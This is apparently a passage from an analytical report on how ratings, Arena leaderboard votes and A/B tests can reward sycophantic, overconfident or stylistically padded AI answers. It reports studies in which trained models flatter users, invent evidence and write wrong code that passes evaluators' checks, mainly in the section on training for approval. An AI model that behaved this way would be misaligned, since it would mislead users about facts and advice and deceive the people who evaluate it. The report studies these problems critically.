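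The warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, how good they thought the reply was or whether they would return. In this setting, agreement raised the ratings by itself. This makes it less likely that curtness alone explains the low marks of Naveed and Fain's objective persona, though participants in that study were discussing policy rather than their own behaviour.

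Intention to return is a weaker measure than retention. Cheng and colleagues asked participants right after one session how likely they were to come back, on a 1 to 7 scale. In the live chats, the average was about 0.6 points, or 13%, higher with the affirming model. This doesn't mean that 13% more people would have come back the next week.

Their experiments also had no neutral reply, because people often took the neutral replies the researchers tried as quiet approval. The gap in ratings between affirming and disapproving replies could therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as enjoyment of affirmation. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants each talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these participants,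 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected from random choice.

A product's log would show only a win for the sycophantic assistant, but the reasons participants gave help to interpret the vote. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say their choice was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often praised the objectivity of its advice.

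### Ratings before and after users act

Participants in an experiment usually rate an assistant within minutes, before its advice has had any consequences. *Who's in Charge?* looks at people who brought their own decisions to Claude.ai, and distinguishes three ways an exchange could mislead them. It could distort a user's beliefs, for instance by confirming a theory that others are persecuting them; their value judgements, for instance by declaring a partner "toxic" without asking what the user cares about; or their actions, for instance by writing every word of a message to a former partner. Agreement is only part of this, but sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting beliefs.

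Such conversations received above-average approval in all three categories and across subject areas. But when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted on the advice, the positive share of ratings for value judgements and actions fell well below the baseline. Users who had sent messages that Claude drafted wrote things like "it wasn't me", and some reported damaged relationships. For beliefs, approval stayed above the baseline, presumably because users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still held that belief.

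The fall in approval is less informative than it looks because the signs that someone had acted on a distorted judgement or plan often included expressions of regret, which the researchers offer as the explanation for the low ratings. In effect, the analysis partly selected for unhappy users. It also missed users who regretted a message but never mentioned it to Claude. The analysis is better evidence that an early thumbs-up does not predict how a user will feel later than it is of how often people change their minds.

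The ratings come from a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions between late 2024 and late 2025, which is separate from the 1.5 million conversations, all from one week in December 2025, for which the study is best known. Fewer than one in ten of the rated interactions showed moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Cases in which users had acted were probably much rarer. They made up less than 1% of the 1.5 million conversations in every subject area, and two groups of such cases that the researchers describe in detail contain about 50 instances each. The finding about approval after users act may therefore be based on a small sample, though the finding about approval beforehand is based on a large one.

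Anthropic adds in its summary that the sample probably over-represents the extremes, as thumbs data usually does. There is also no record of how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who ask an assistant to settle a moral question may be inclined to approve of whatever it tells them, in which case the high ratings would reflect the kind of user rather than the kind of answer.

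The researchers tested the second possibility indirectly, using a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The answers that the preference model scored highest were about as disempowering as the average. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, rather than on user clicks alone, but it still did not reliably score disempowering answers lower.

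### Errors that users can see

The experiments above mostly asked people to rate replies on matters of opinion or conduct, where an agreeable answer is hard to refute. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, used factual questions instead, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Fifty participants used ordinary ChatGPT, and another 50 used a customised version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Participants gave a first and a final answer to each of three questions. Between the two answers, they had to consult the model on the first question and could choose whether to consult it on the other two.

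In the ChatGPT group, 47 of 50 people used the model and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group. Trust, measured by questionnaire before and after the task, rose in the ChatGPT group and fell in the sycophantic group.

Half of each group learned the correct answer after each question. In the sycophantic group, trust fell significantly among people who saw the correct answers but did not change significantly among those who didn't. Carro nevertheless concludes that people distrust the agreement itself, whether or not it leads them into error. The main evidence is the responses of 16 people in the sycophantic group who never saw the correct answers and followed the model throughout. Fifteen said its answers were not reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them. The two results are compatible, because people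 can notice that an assistant echoes them and still lose more trust when they find out it was wrong.

These 16 people also show how implicit signals can mislead. They kept using an assistant they considered unreliable and adopted its answers, so usage data would make them look like some of its most loyal users.

Carro's sycophantic model was deliberately extreme, and many participants attributed its behaviour to the special version or the instructions they had entered. Carro also excluded another 70 participants, some because they hadn't followed the instructions and others because their model had given accurate answers instead of agreeing. People who met subtler sycophancy in a product they already trusted might not notice it. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help kept novices from correcting their misconceptions during a technical task. Novices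 are the least able to notice that an answer is wrong.

Users become dissatisfied with a sycophantic answer only when something outside the conversation shows them it was wrong. With code, they can find out within seconds that it doesn't run, but bad advice about dealing with a sister may take months to prove bad, and the user may never connect the outcome with the advice.

### Praise that gives the agreement away

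People also react badly to agreement that comes with too much praise. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people each discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of an assistant. The assistant either moved towards the participant's opinion or kept to a balanced view, and either complimented the participant or stayed neutral in tone.

When the assistant's tone was neutral, participants found it more authentic and trusted it more if it shifted to agree with them. When it also paid compliments, the same shift made it seem less authentic and lowered their trust. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal without much thought, but that several at once make them question the assistant's motives.

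Low ratings for a sycophantic model may show only that users dislike clumsy sycophancy. Suppose a company starts with a model that agrees with users and gushes over them, then trains it to get better ratings. The model could improve its scores by dropping the compliments and still agreeing, which would make it mislead users more effectively.

Cheng and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern. Affirming replies raised participants' belief in the assistant's integrity, but less so when the reply had a warm, human-like tone. This difference was barely statistically significant and did not appear in any of their other measures.

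Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked which parts of sycophancy people dislike. Participants read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else, then used a set of statements to describe the chatbot. The researchers used statistical analysis to group the useful statements into three traits: uncritical agreement (supporting the other person's viewpoint without questioning it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation). The table gives each trait's correlations with trust in the chatbot and with the intention to use it, in two samples of almost 300 people each.

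| Trait | Trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |

Readers disliked grovelling and liked enthusiasm, but uncritical agreement made almost no difference to them. Enthusiasm alone isn't much of a fault, and a grader that counted it as sycophancy would penalise something users reasonably enjoy. The result for agreement is more worrying, because failing to question a user probably causes most of the harm in advice, and readers didn't mark the chatbot down for it.

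These are correlations between impressions, so someone who liked a chatbot for other reasons may also have judged it less obsequious. The participants were also reading flattery of someone else, which is easy to recognise and doesn't benefit the reader. People may take the same praise of themselves as a fair assessment, as those who called Cheng and colleagues' affirming models objective apparently did. Ratings from outside readers may therefore be better than users' own ratings at revealing flattery, though they seem no better at revealing plain agreement.

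### What people come to an assistant for

People who post about ChatGPT's sycophancy on Reddit mostly complain about it, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026). Those who want accuracy object that the model accepts their corrections even when the corrections are wrong. Some lost motivation after learning that their confidence in a piece of work came from flattery. A minority defended the behaviour, some comparing it to psychotherapy techniques. Like thumbs ratings, these posts come from volunteers, so they show that some users dislike sycophancy but not how common that dislike is.

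The split also appears in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Some participants called the chatbots "pandering" or "too pro-me", and one worried that an assistant which only says what people want to hear would never question their behaviour. Others valued the validation, often because nobody in their lives would offer it. For someone with no other support, a thumbs-up for a validating answer may be an accurate report of what they needed at that moment, but it doesn't show whether the assistant would have told them if they were making a mistake.

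What people say they want from AI in general differs from what they approve. In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, cited by Naveed and Fain, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. People can want a truthful assistant and still enjoy an agreeable one, particularly if the agreement passes for an honest opinion.

Genuine dislike of sycophancy among some users won't necessarily show up in an overall rating, which averages over everything people use the assistant for. In an invented example, version B of an assistant agrees with users more than version A does. When people want support or an opinion, the share of ratings that are positive rises from 70% with A to 76% with B. When they ask something they can check, it falls from 70% to 55%. If a fifth of the ratings concern checkable questions, B's overall share is

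$$0.8 \times 76\% + 0.2 \times 55\% = 71.8\%,$$

and B beats A's 70%. If the proportion is three tenths, B gets 69.7% and loses narrowly. The two versions behave exactly the same in both cases, so a company whose users mostly want someone to talk to would release the more sycophantic version, and one whose users mostly write code would reject it.

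## Confidence, length and polish

In that last example, people marked version B down when they could check its answer. Users can't check most answers when they rate them, so a confident error often looks correct, while a hedge is visible at once. Ratings can therefore favour overconfidence even if every user would prefer a candid assistant.

### How many errors users have to catch

Take two invented variants of an assistant that both know the answer to 70% of questions. On the other 30%, the candid variant says that it isn't sure, and the confident variant asserts something wrong. Suppose users approve of 90% of answers that look right, 60% of hedges and 10% of answers in which they catch an error. The candid variant's approval is

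$$0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 81\%.$$

The confident variant's approval depends on the share $c$ of its errors that users catch before they rate:

$$0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times \big[(1-c) \times 90\% + c \times 10\%\big].$$

If users catch 20% of errors, the bracketed term is 74% and the total is 85.2%. The confident variant wins by 4.2 points, although 24% of its answers are errors that users believed. Both variants would score 70% on a benchmark that counts only correct answers.

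Candour wins only if the bracket falls below the 60% that a hedge earns. The bracket equals $90\% - 80\% \times c$, so users must catch more than 37.5% of errors. In general the break-even point is

$$c^* = \frac{A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{hedge}}}{A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{caught}}},$$

where the three $A$s are the approval rates for answers that look right, hedges and caught errors. The 70% has dropped out. A more knowledgeable model narrows the gap between the variants (if both knew 95% of answers, the confident one would lead by only 0.7 points) but doesn't change which of them wins.

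The result depends heavily on how often users approve of hedges. If they approved of 80% of them, perhaps because each hedge explained where to look the answer up, hedging would get more approval than answering confidently once users caught more than 12.5% of errors. If they approved of 45%, they would have to catch more than 56% of errors.

Errors that users discover after rating a response don't affect the rating. If users eventually discover about half of the errors but only a fifth before rating, the ratings still favour the confident variant.

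### What raters overlook

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers containing deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring several qualities separately, instead of asking for one overall verdict, considerably improved the language models' evaluations, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations. The crowdworkers may not have noticed the errors, in which case a separate question about accuracy would not help.

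Replacing people with automated judges doesn't remove the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that language models acting as judges also put style ahead of factuality and safety.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites Hosking and colleagues (2023) for the finding that people approve of flawed answers that sound assertive, and Kabir and colleagues (2023) for a similar finding about verbose answers. Naveed and Fain's objective persona, which was instructed to admit uncertainty, got the lowest ratings of their four personas, but its instructions also changed its tone and length.

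### Training on approval

Wen and colleagues asked whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder to catch. They used two small models from 2023 and two tasks. In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

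The reading evaluators were 35 experienced readers who had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. The programming evaluators were 10 students with Python experience who had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built from earlier judges' verdicts on similar arguments and once with a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. The last two columns of the table show how often evaluators approved wrong answers.

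| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judges | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, but approval clearly improved each time. In the reading task, evaluators withheld approval from 59% and 53% of the wrong answers before training, and from 35% and 30% afterwards. In the invented example above, that drop would be enough to turn a win for candour into a loss.

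Evaluators who judged the programs were no less careful with the trained model's work. They spent slightly longer on it (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were more tangled, with fewer helper functions, and some passed every test the evaluator wrote. In the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled evaluators far less often.

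A later re-analysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. They found in the code that the model answering the questions had seen only a short opening section of each passage, and the reward model had seen none of it. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly or be rewarded for doing so, which left persuasiveness as the main thing to improve.

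Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, with a newer model, the full passage for both models and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passage and hid it from the reward model, as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the other reading experiment or the human evaluations. For the programming task they only checked for similar cuts, and found that about a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input limit. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study had not read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this.

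The human result partly survives, because people who had the passage in front of them did approve of more wrong answers from the trained model. The re-analysis undermines the claim that standard training on annotators' judgements produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept, however, that training on user clicks has led production systems to mislead people. A user who asks for a summary of a report they haven't read, much like the faulty reward model, has to judge the argument without the source.

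### From votes to scores

Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers or declare a tie, began as a research project at UC Berkeley and has since changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena. The operators don't simply average each model's wins, because a model that had faced weak opponents would look too strong. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength $R$ and predicts the outcome of a vote from the difference between the two strengths. On the scale that the site uses,

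$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

The published scores are the ones that best fit all the votes. A lead of 100 points means that a model should win 64% of votes against its rival, and a lead of 17 points means 52%.

The scores reflect whatever moved the voters, including the length and layout of the answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate this from the rest by adding style to the formula. With $\beta$ for a model's strength and $\sigma$ for the S-shaped curve used earlier, the corrected version for length alone is

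$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z\big), \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B},$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ measures how much voters favour the longer one. Dividing by the total means that a gap of 20 tokens hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 tokens ($z$ = 0.02) but matters between 20 and 40 ($z$ = 0.33). The full version also counts headers, bold text and lists.

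Suppose that $\gamma$ = 1 and that two models, A and B, are equally good, but A's answers are three times as long, so $z$ = 0.5. A will win 62% of votes, and the uncorrected formula converts this to a lead of about 87 points. In the corrected formula, the length term accounts for the whole lead, and both models get the same strength.

On the real votes, the correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place. Length had the largest effect of any style feature. Scale AI's rival leaderboard also corrects for length and formatting, as well as loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

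Li and colleagues point out that their analysis is observational. Longer answers may be better, for instance when they show the steps of a calculation, and the correction then removes some real quality along with the padding. The right correction also depends on what the assistant is used for. In August 2025, Arena's operators removed the correction from the default ranking of search assistants because style affected those votes differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

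Tone has a separate effect. Arena had a language model label the tone of each answer, then added the labels and the number of emojis to its rating formula. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a 100-point lead. Neutral answers, defined as calm, factual and objective, lost to every tone except mildly negative. They lost narrowly even to very negative answers, probably because some visitors ask a model to insult them for fun. After this correction, Claude 3.7 rose in the rankings and Grok-3 fell. These figures are observational too, so some of the cheerful answers may have won because they were better.

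None of the features measures how certain an answer sounds. A confident wrong answer and a hedged answer with the same length and formatting get the same style correction, so if voters prefer the wrong answer, that preference counts towards the model's estimated strength.

### The Llama 4 version tuned for votes

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Meta's announcement cited an LMArena score of 1417, second to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the score was for an "experimental chat version" that differed from the released model. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison at first assumed they were the same, then corrected himself in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*.

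LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the votes with the prompts and answers. In these, the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies and added the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

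Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that it had optimised this one for chat. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. The experimental version was among the models that fell in the rankings when Arena corrected for tone and emojis.

This case matters even if nobody cheated. Voters probably did enjoy the experimental version's answers more. But a company can greatly increase a model's votes by post-training it to win them, and a high rank is then poor evidence that the model is more accurate or better at admitting what it doesn't know.

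### Testing many variants and publishing one

Shortly afterwards, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4 came out, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. Companies could test several variants anonymously, choose one to release and leave the other scores unpublished. Many of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

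The best of several scores tends to be inflated, even if the variants are identical, because it is likely to be a lucky one. With $N$ identical variants and a standard error of $s$ points, the best score exceeds the true one by $k_N s$ on average, where $k_N$ is about 0.56 for two variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same small Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four models in between. The 95% intervals of roughly 21 points either way imply a standard error of about 11, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, but even their intervals overlap slightly.

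The paper also reports a simulated gain, but gives it as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. The estimates of 22 and 11 points are compatible, because more votes mean a smaller standard error.

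LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine Cohere variants since the start of 2025. In its first reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address companies choosing the best scorer from dozens of variants.

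Fresh votes remove the luck, as LMArena argues, but they don't remove the effect of choosing between variants that really differ. If a company tests 27 versions and releases the one voters like best, new voters will probably like it too. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, but whether it does depends on what the voters could see. A company that tested the candid and confident variants from the start of this section would release the confident one, and fresh votes would confirm the choice.

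Companies can also train on data they collect from Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data and raised the share from that source from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result is not evidence about human votes. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, though some of the gain may have been in style, given what Feuer et al. found about such judges.

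Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model that it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in, to account for luck in the earlier votes. In May 2026, it began correcting for two further biases in votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. In October 2026, it added an Alignment Index, which ranks models by failures in real agent sessions, such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

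## What an A/B test of two models estimates

Unlike leaderboard visitors, who choose whether to vote, users in an A/B test don't choose their arm, so a difference between the arms is strong evidence that the new version changed the metric. It is much weaker evidence about why the metric changed, and a change in the model's dispositions is only one possible reason.

### From random assignment to a confidence interval

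In *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of their textbook on A/B testing, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) recommend assigning users rather than single visits, and keeping each user in the same arm for the whole test. They use Microsoft's Office 365 to show how comparisons without random assignment can mislead. Subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, but only because heavy users see more crashes and also tend to stay. A company that compared people who picked a new model from a menu with people who kept the old one would have the same problem.

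To see what the test estimates, imagine two versions of the same week for each user $i$. With the new model the user's metric would be $Y_i(1)$, and with the old one $Y_i(0)$. The quantity of interest is the average difference over all $N$ users:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\big).$$

No one can observe both weeks for the same person. But if the company assigns users at random, each arm is a random sample of the same population, so the control arm shows what would have happened to the test arm under the old model. The difference between the arms' averages is then an unbiased estimate of $\tau$, as *Leveraging covariate adjustments at scale in online A/B testing* (2023) explains. It can be too high or too low in any single test.

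Many of the people a company assigns won't open the product during the test, so analysts usually count only those who reached the point where the versions differ. The comparison is fair as long as this rule works the same way in both arms. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) describes a simple check, comparing the number of users in each arm with the planned split. Suppose a company planned equal arms but finds 100,000 users in the control arm and 98,000 in the test arm. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tests. The new version may be crashing before it logs some visits, in which case the missing users are probably among the least satisfied.

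The company then measures behaviour over a fixed readout window, often a week. Some effects fade or build up after the window closes. Short windows also give heavy users too much weight. Someone who opens an assistant every day is certain to appear in a one-week test, but someone who opens it once a month has about a one in four chance of appearing. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) analyses this bias.

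Finally, the analysts calculate the lift and its confidence interval. A lift is a ratio of two uncertain averages. Let $m_T$ and $m_C$ be the test and control averages and $s_T$ and $s_C$ their standard errors. Meta uses Fieller's method, which includes in the 95% interval every ratio $r$ for which

$$\frac{|m_T - r\,m_C|}{\sqrt{s_T^2 + r^2 s_C^2}} \le 1.96.$$

Suppose users in the control arm are active on 20% of days on average and users in the test arm on 21%, and individual users' shares have a standard deviation of 0.25. With 62,500 users in each arm, the standard error of each arm's mean is 0.25/250 = 0.001. The lift is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6% to 6.4%. The interval excludes zero, so the lift is statistically significant. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many users.

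Companies can test the procedure by giving both arms the same version. About 5% of these comparisons should come out significant by chance, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012). A team that compares 20 unrelated metrics should therefore expect about one false alarm even if the new model changes nothing.

### A rise in the metric can come from a worse product

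A randomized experiment can still use a bad metric. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and revenue per user rose by over 30% because the advertisements looked more relevant next to bad results. The experiment correctly showed that the bug caused both increases. Kohavi and colleagues concluded that Bing should aim for more sessions per user, on the assumption that satisfied people come back.

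That assumption is reasonable for a search engine but less safe for an assistant, because people may also come back for flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants were more inclined to return to a model that affirmed them, even though the affirmation left them less willing to repair their relationships.

Some companies now try to predict the result of an A/B test before running it. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath et al., 2026) describes a tool that Meta uses on a general assistant. Each candidate model answers 4,832 fixed prompts. A classifier estimates how likely each answer is to bring the user back within six hours, and a formula fitted to earlier tests converts these scores into an expected change in seven-day engagement. In 113 later comparisons, the tool never predicted a rise when the A/B test found a significant fall, or the reverse, whereas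 the classifier's raw scores did so 31 times. The tool agreed less with the A/B tests when the two models had similar capabilities, which is when differences in manner probably matter most.

The researchers warn that a poorly chosen label produces a precise score for the wrong thing. Checking the tool against A/B tests can't reveal this if the A/B tests measure the wrong thing too. If flattery brought people back, the tool would learn to favour flattery and would still make accurate predictions.

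### Meta's tests of its role-play characters

Nie and colleagues describe their A/B tests in unusual detail. For a week, eligible users received either the new model or the one then in production, with about 10% of traffic in each arm. Besides breadth, the average share of periods in which users engaged, the researchers measured depth. Let $S_i$ be user $i$'s total engagement over the week (messages sent, for example), and $A_i$ a marker that equals 1 if the user engaged at all and 0 otherwise. Then

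$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}.$$

Depth is therefore the average engagement among people who engaged at all. The table gives the lifts for the eight versions after the public launch, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Version | Lift in breadth (%) | Lift in depth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.52 (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| V9 | 1.73 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.38 (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| V10 | 2.09 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) |
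| V11 | 4.47 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) |
| V12 | 0.05 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| V13 | 2.12 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) |
| V14 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) |
| V15 | 0.41 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) |

If users of the previous model were active on 20% of days, V14's 8.8% lift would raise this to 21.8%. V11 raised breadth by about half as much but raised depth by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues say seven of the eight versions improved both metrics. In their results, each metric rose in seven tests, but both rose in only six, and both rose significantly in four. V12, the over-optimised version, reduced depth. Overall engagement also grew over these months, but Nie and colleagues attribute only part of that growth to the new models.

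The researchers also tracked 11 characteristics of the models' responses. Some describe form, such as length, lists, emojis and walls of text. Others describe manner or compliance, such as positive sentiment, preachiness, cooperativeness, false refusals and violations of a character's instructions. None covers sycophancy or factual accuracy. A reply that kindly corrects someone and one that flatters them can both count as positive. A character that tells a user they treated a friend badly might even score worse if the grader found the reply preachy.

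Nie and colleagues report that positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% of responses. Their detailed results give 47.3% for V1 and 63.0% for V8 and stop there, so the rise came before the large lifts of V11 and V14. The share of responses with emojis fell from 22.7% in V8 to 10.3% in V9, rose to 20.2% in V10 and was 16.7% in V12, the last version with a figure. The text gives a much larger swing in emoji use, 238.5%, but this matches the growth in responses with lists, from 3.9% to 13.2%, so the researchers may have mixed up the two.

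They did check the models' knowledge with standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scores rose from 84.1% to 85.2% between V10 and V11 and fell from 84.9% to 84.5% between V13 and V14. This suggests that the models kept most of their knowledge, but it is little evidence of how sycophantic they were. Naveed and Fain's four personas also scored within about a point of each other on a similar test, although one of them gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. People may want a fictional character to play along, so these omissions matter less for Meta's product than they would for an assistant that gives advice. But they leave no way to tell from the published results whether V11 or V14 was more sycophantic than its predecessor.

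### Versions differ in many ways at once

Some of Meta's lifts had nothing to do with how the characters conversed. V9 introduced image generation on request, and in V10 the model began adding images without being asked. Nie and colleagues describe images as the main reason for V10's lift.

V14 had the largest lift in breadth, 8.8%, and it differed from V13 in several ways. The rate at which the model replied in the user's own language rose from 58% to 92% for Spanish and from 45% to 90% for Hindi in Latin script. Walls of text fell from 6.8% of responses to 0.9%, and false refusals in user traffic fell from 19.3% to 14.9%. People who had been getting English replies to Spanish messages would have had good reason to use the characters more. The 8.8% would also include the effect of any change in how readily the model agreed with users.

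In this invented example, a new version replies more often in the user's language and also gives in more readily to mistaken objections. The table shows two possible explanations of the same result.

| | Lift from better language matching alone | Lift from giving way alone | Lift from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users dislike being deferred to | +7% | −1% | +6% |
| Users like being deferred to | +2% | +4% | +6% |

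A two-arm test gives 6% in both cases. In the top row, the company would do better to fix the language problem and leave the model's firmness alone. In the bottom row, two thirds of the gain comes from the model giving way when it shouldn't.

Social scientists have the same difficulty when they study how people react to texts. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) discusses an experiment in which respondents read a description of a political candidate so that researchers can study the effect of mentioning military service. The researchers can randomise only whole descriptions, and those that mention military service may also differ in other ways that affect readers. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) concludes that random assignment is enough to estimate the effect of showing people documents that have a feature, but not the effect of the feature itself. Similarly, an A/B test can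 show the effect of releasing a more sycophantic model without showing the effect of its sycophancy.

One remedy is to choose texts that match in other respects. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) applies this to social media posts with and without profanity, which might otherwise differ in topic. For an assistant, this means building versions that differ in one trait, as Cheng and colleagues did when they varied tone separately from agreement. To separate two traits fully, a company needs four arms (neither trait, each one alone, and both). Five traits would need 32 arms, but only ten can run at once if each gets 10% of traffic.

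In one of Meta's narrower tests, researchers trained two models from the same starting point on the same data, changing only the training method. The newer method gave a 1.52% lift in breadth. This test isolates the effect of the training method, but the two models could still have differed in several traits.

### Depth counts only active users

Depth can rise because people leave. Suppose that an arm has 50 heavy users who send 20 messages a week each and 50 light users who send 2 each. Depth is

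$$\frac{50 \times 20 + 50 \times 2}{100} = 11.$$

If the new version drives away 25 of the light users, depth becomes

$$\frac{50 \times 20 + 25 \times 2}{75} = 14.$$

Depth rises by 27%, although nobody writes more and the total number of messages falls from 1,100 to 1,050. A fall in depth is just as misleading here. A version that attracted 50 more light users would lower depth from 11 to 8.

*Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) warns that a ratio metric is hard to interpret when the new version changes the denominator, and recommends looking at the numerator and denominator separately. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) gives an example from video platforms. If a change increases both plays and likes, but plays increase by a larger percentage, likes per play fall even though the platform would probably prefer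 the change.

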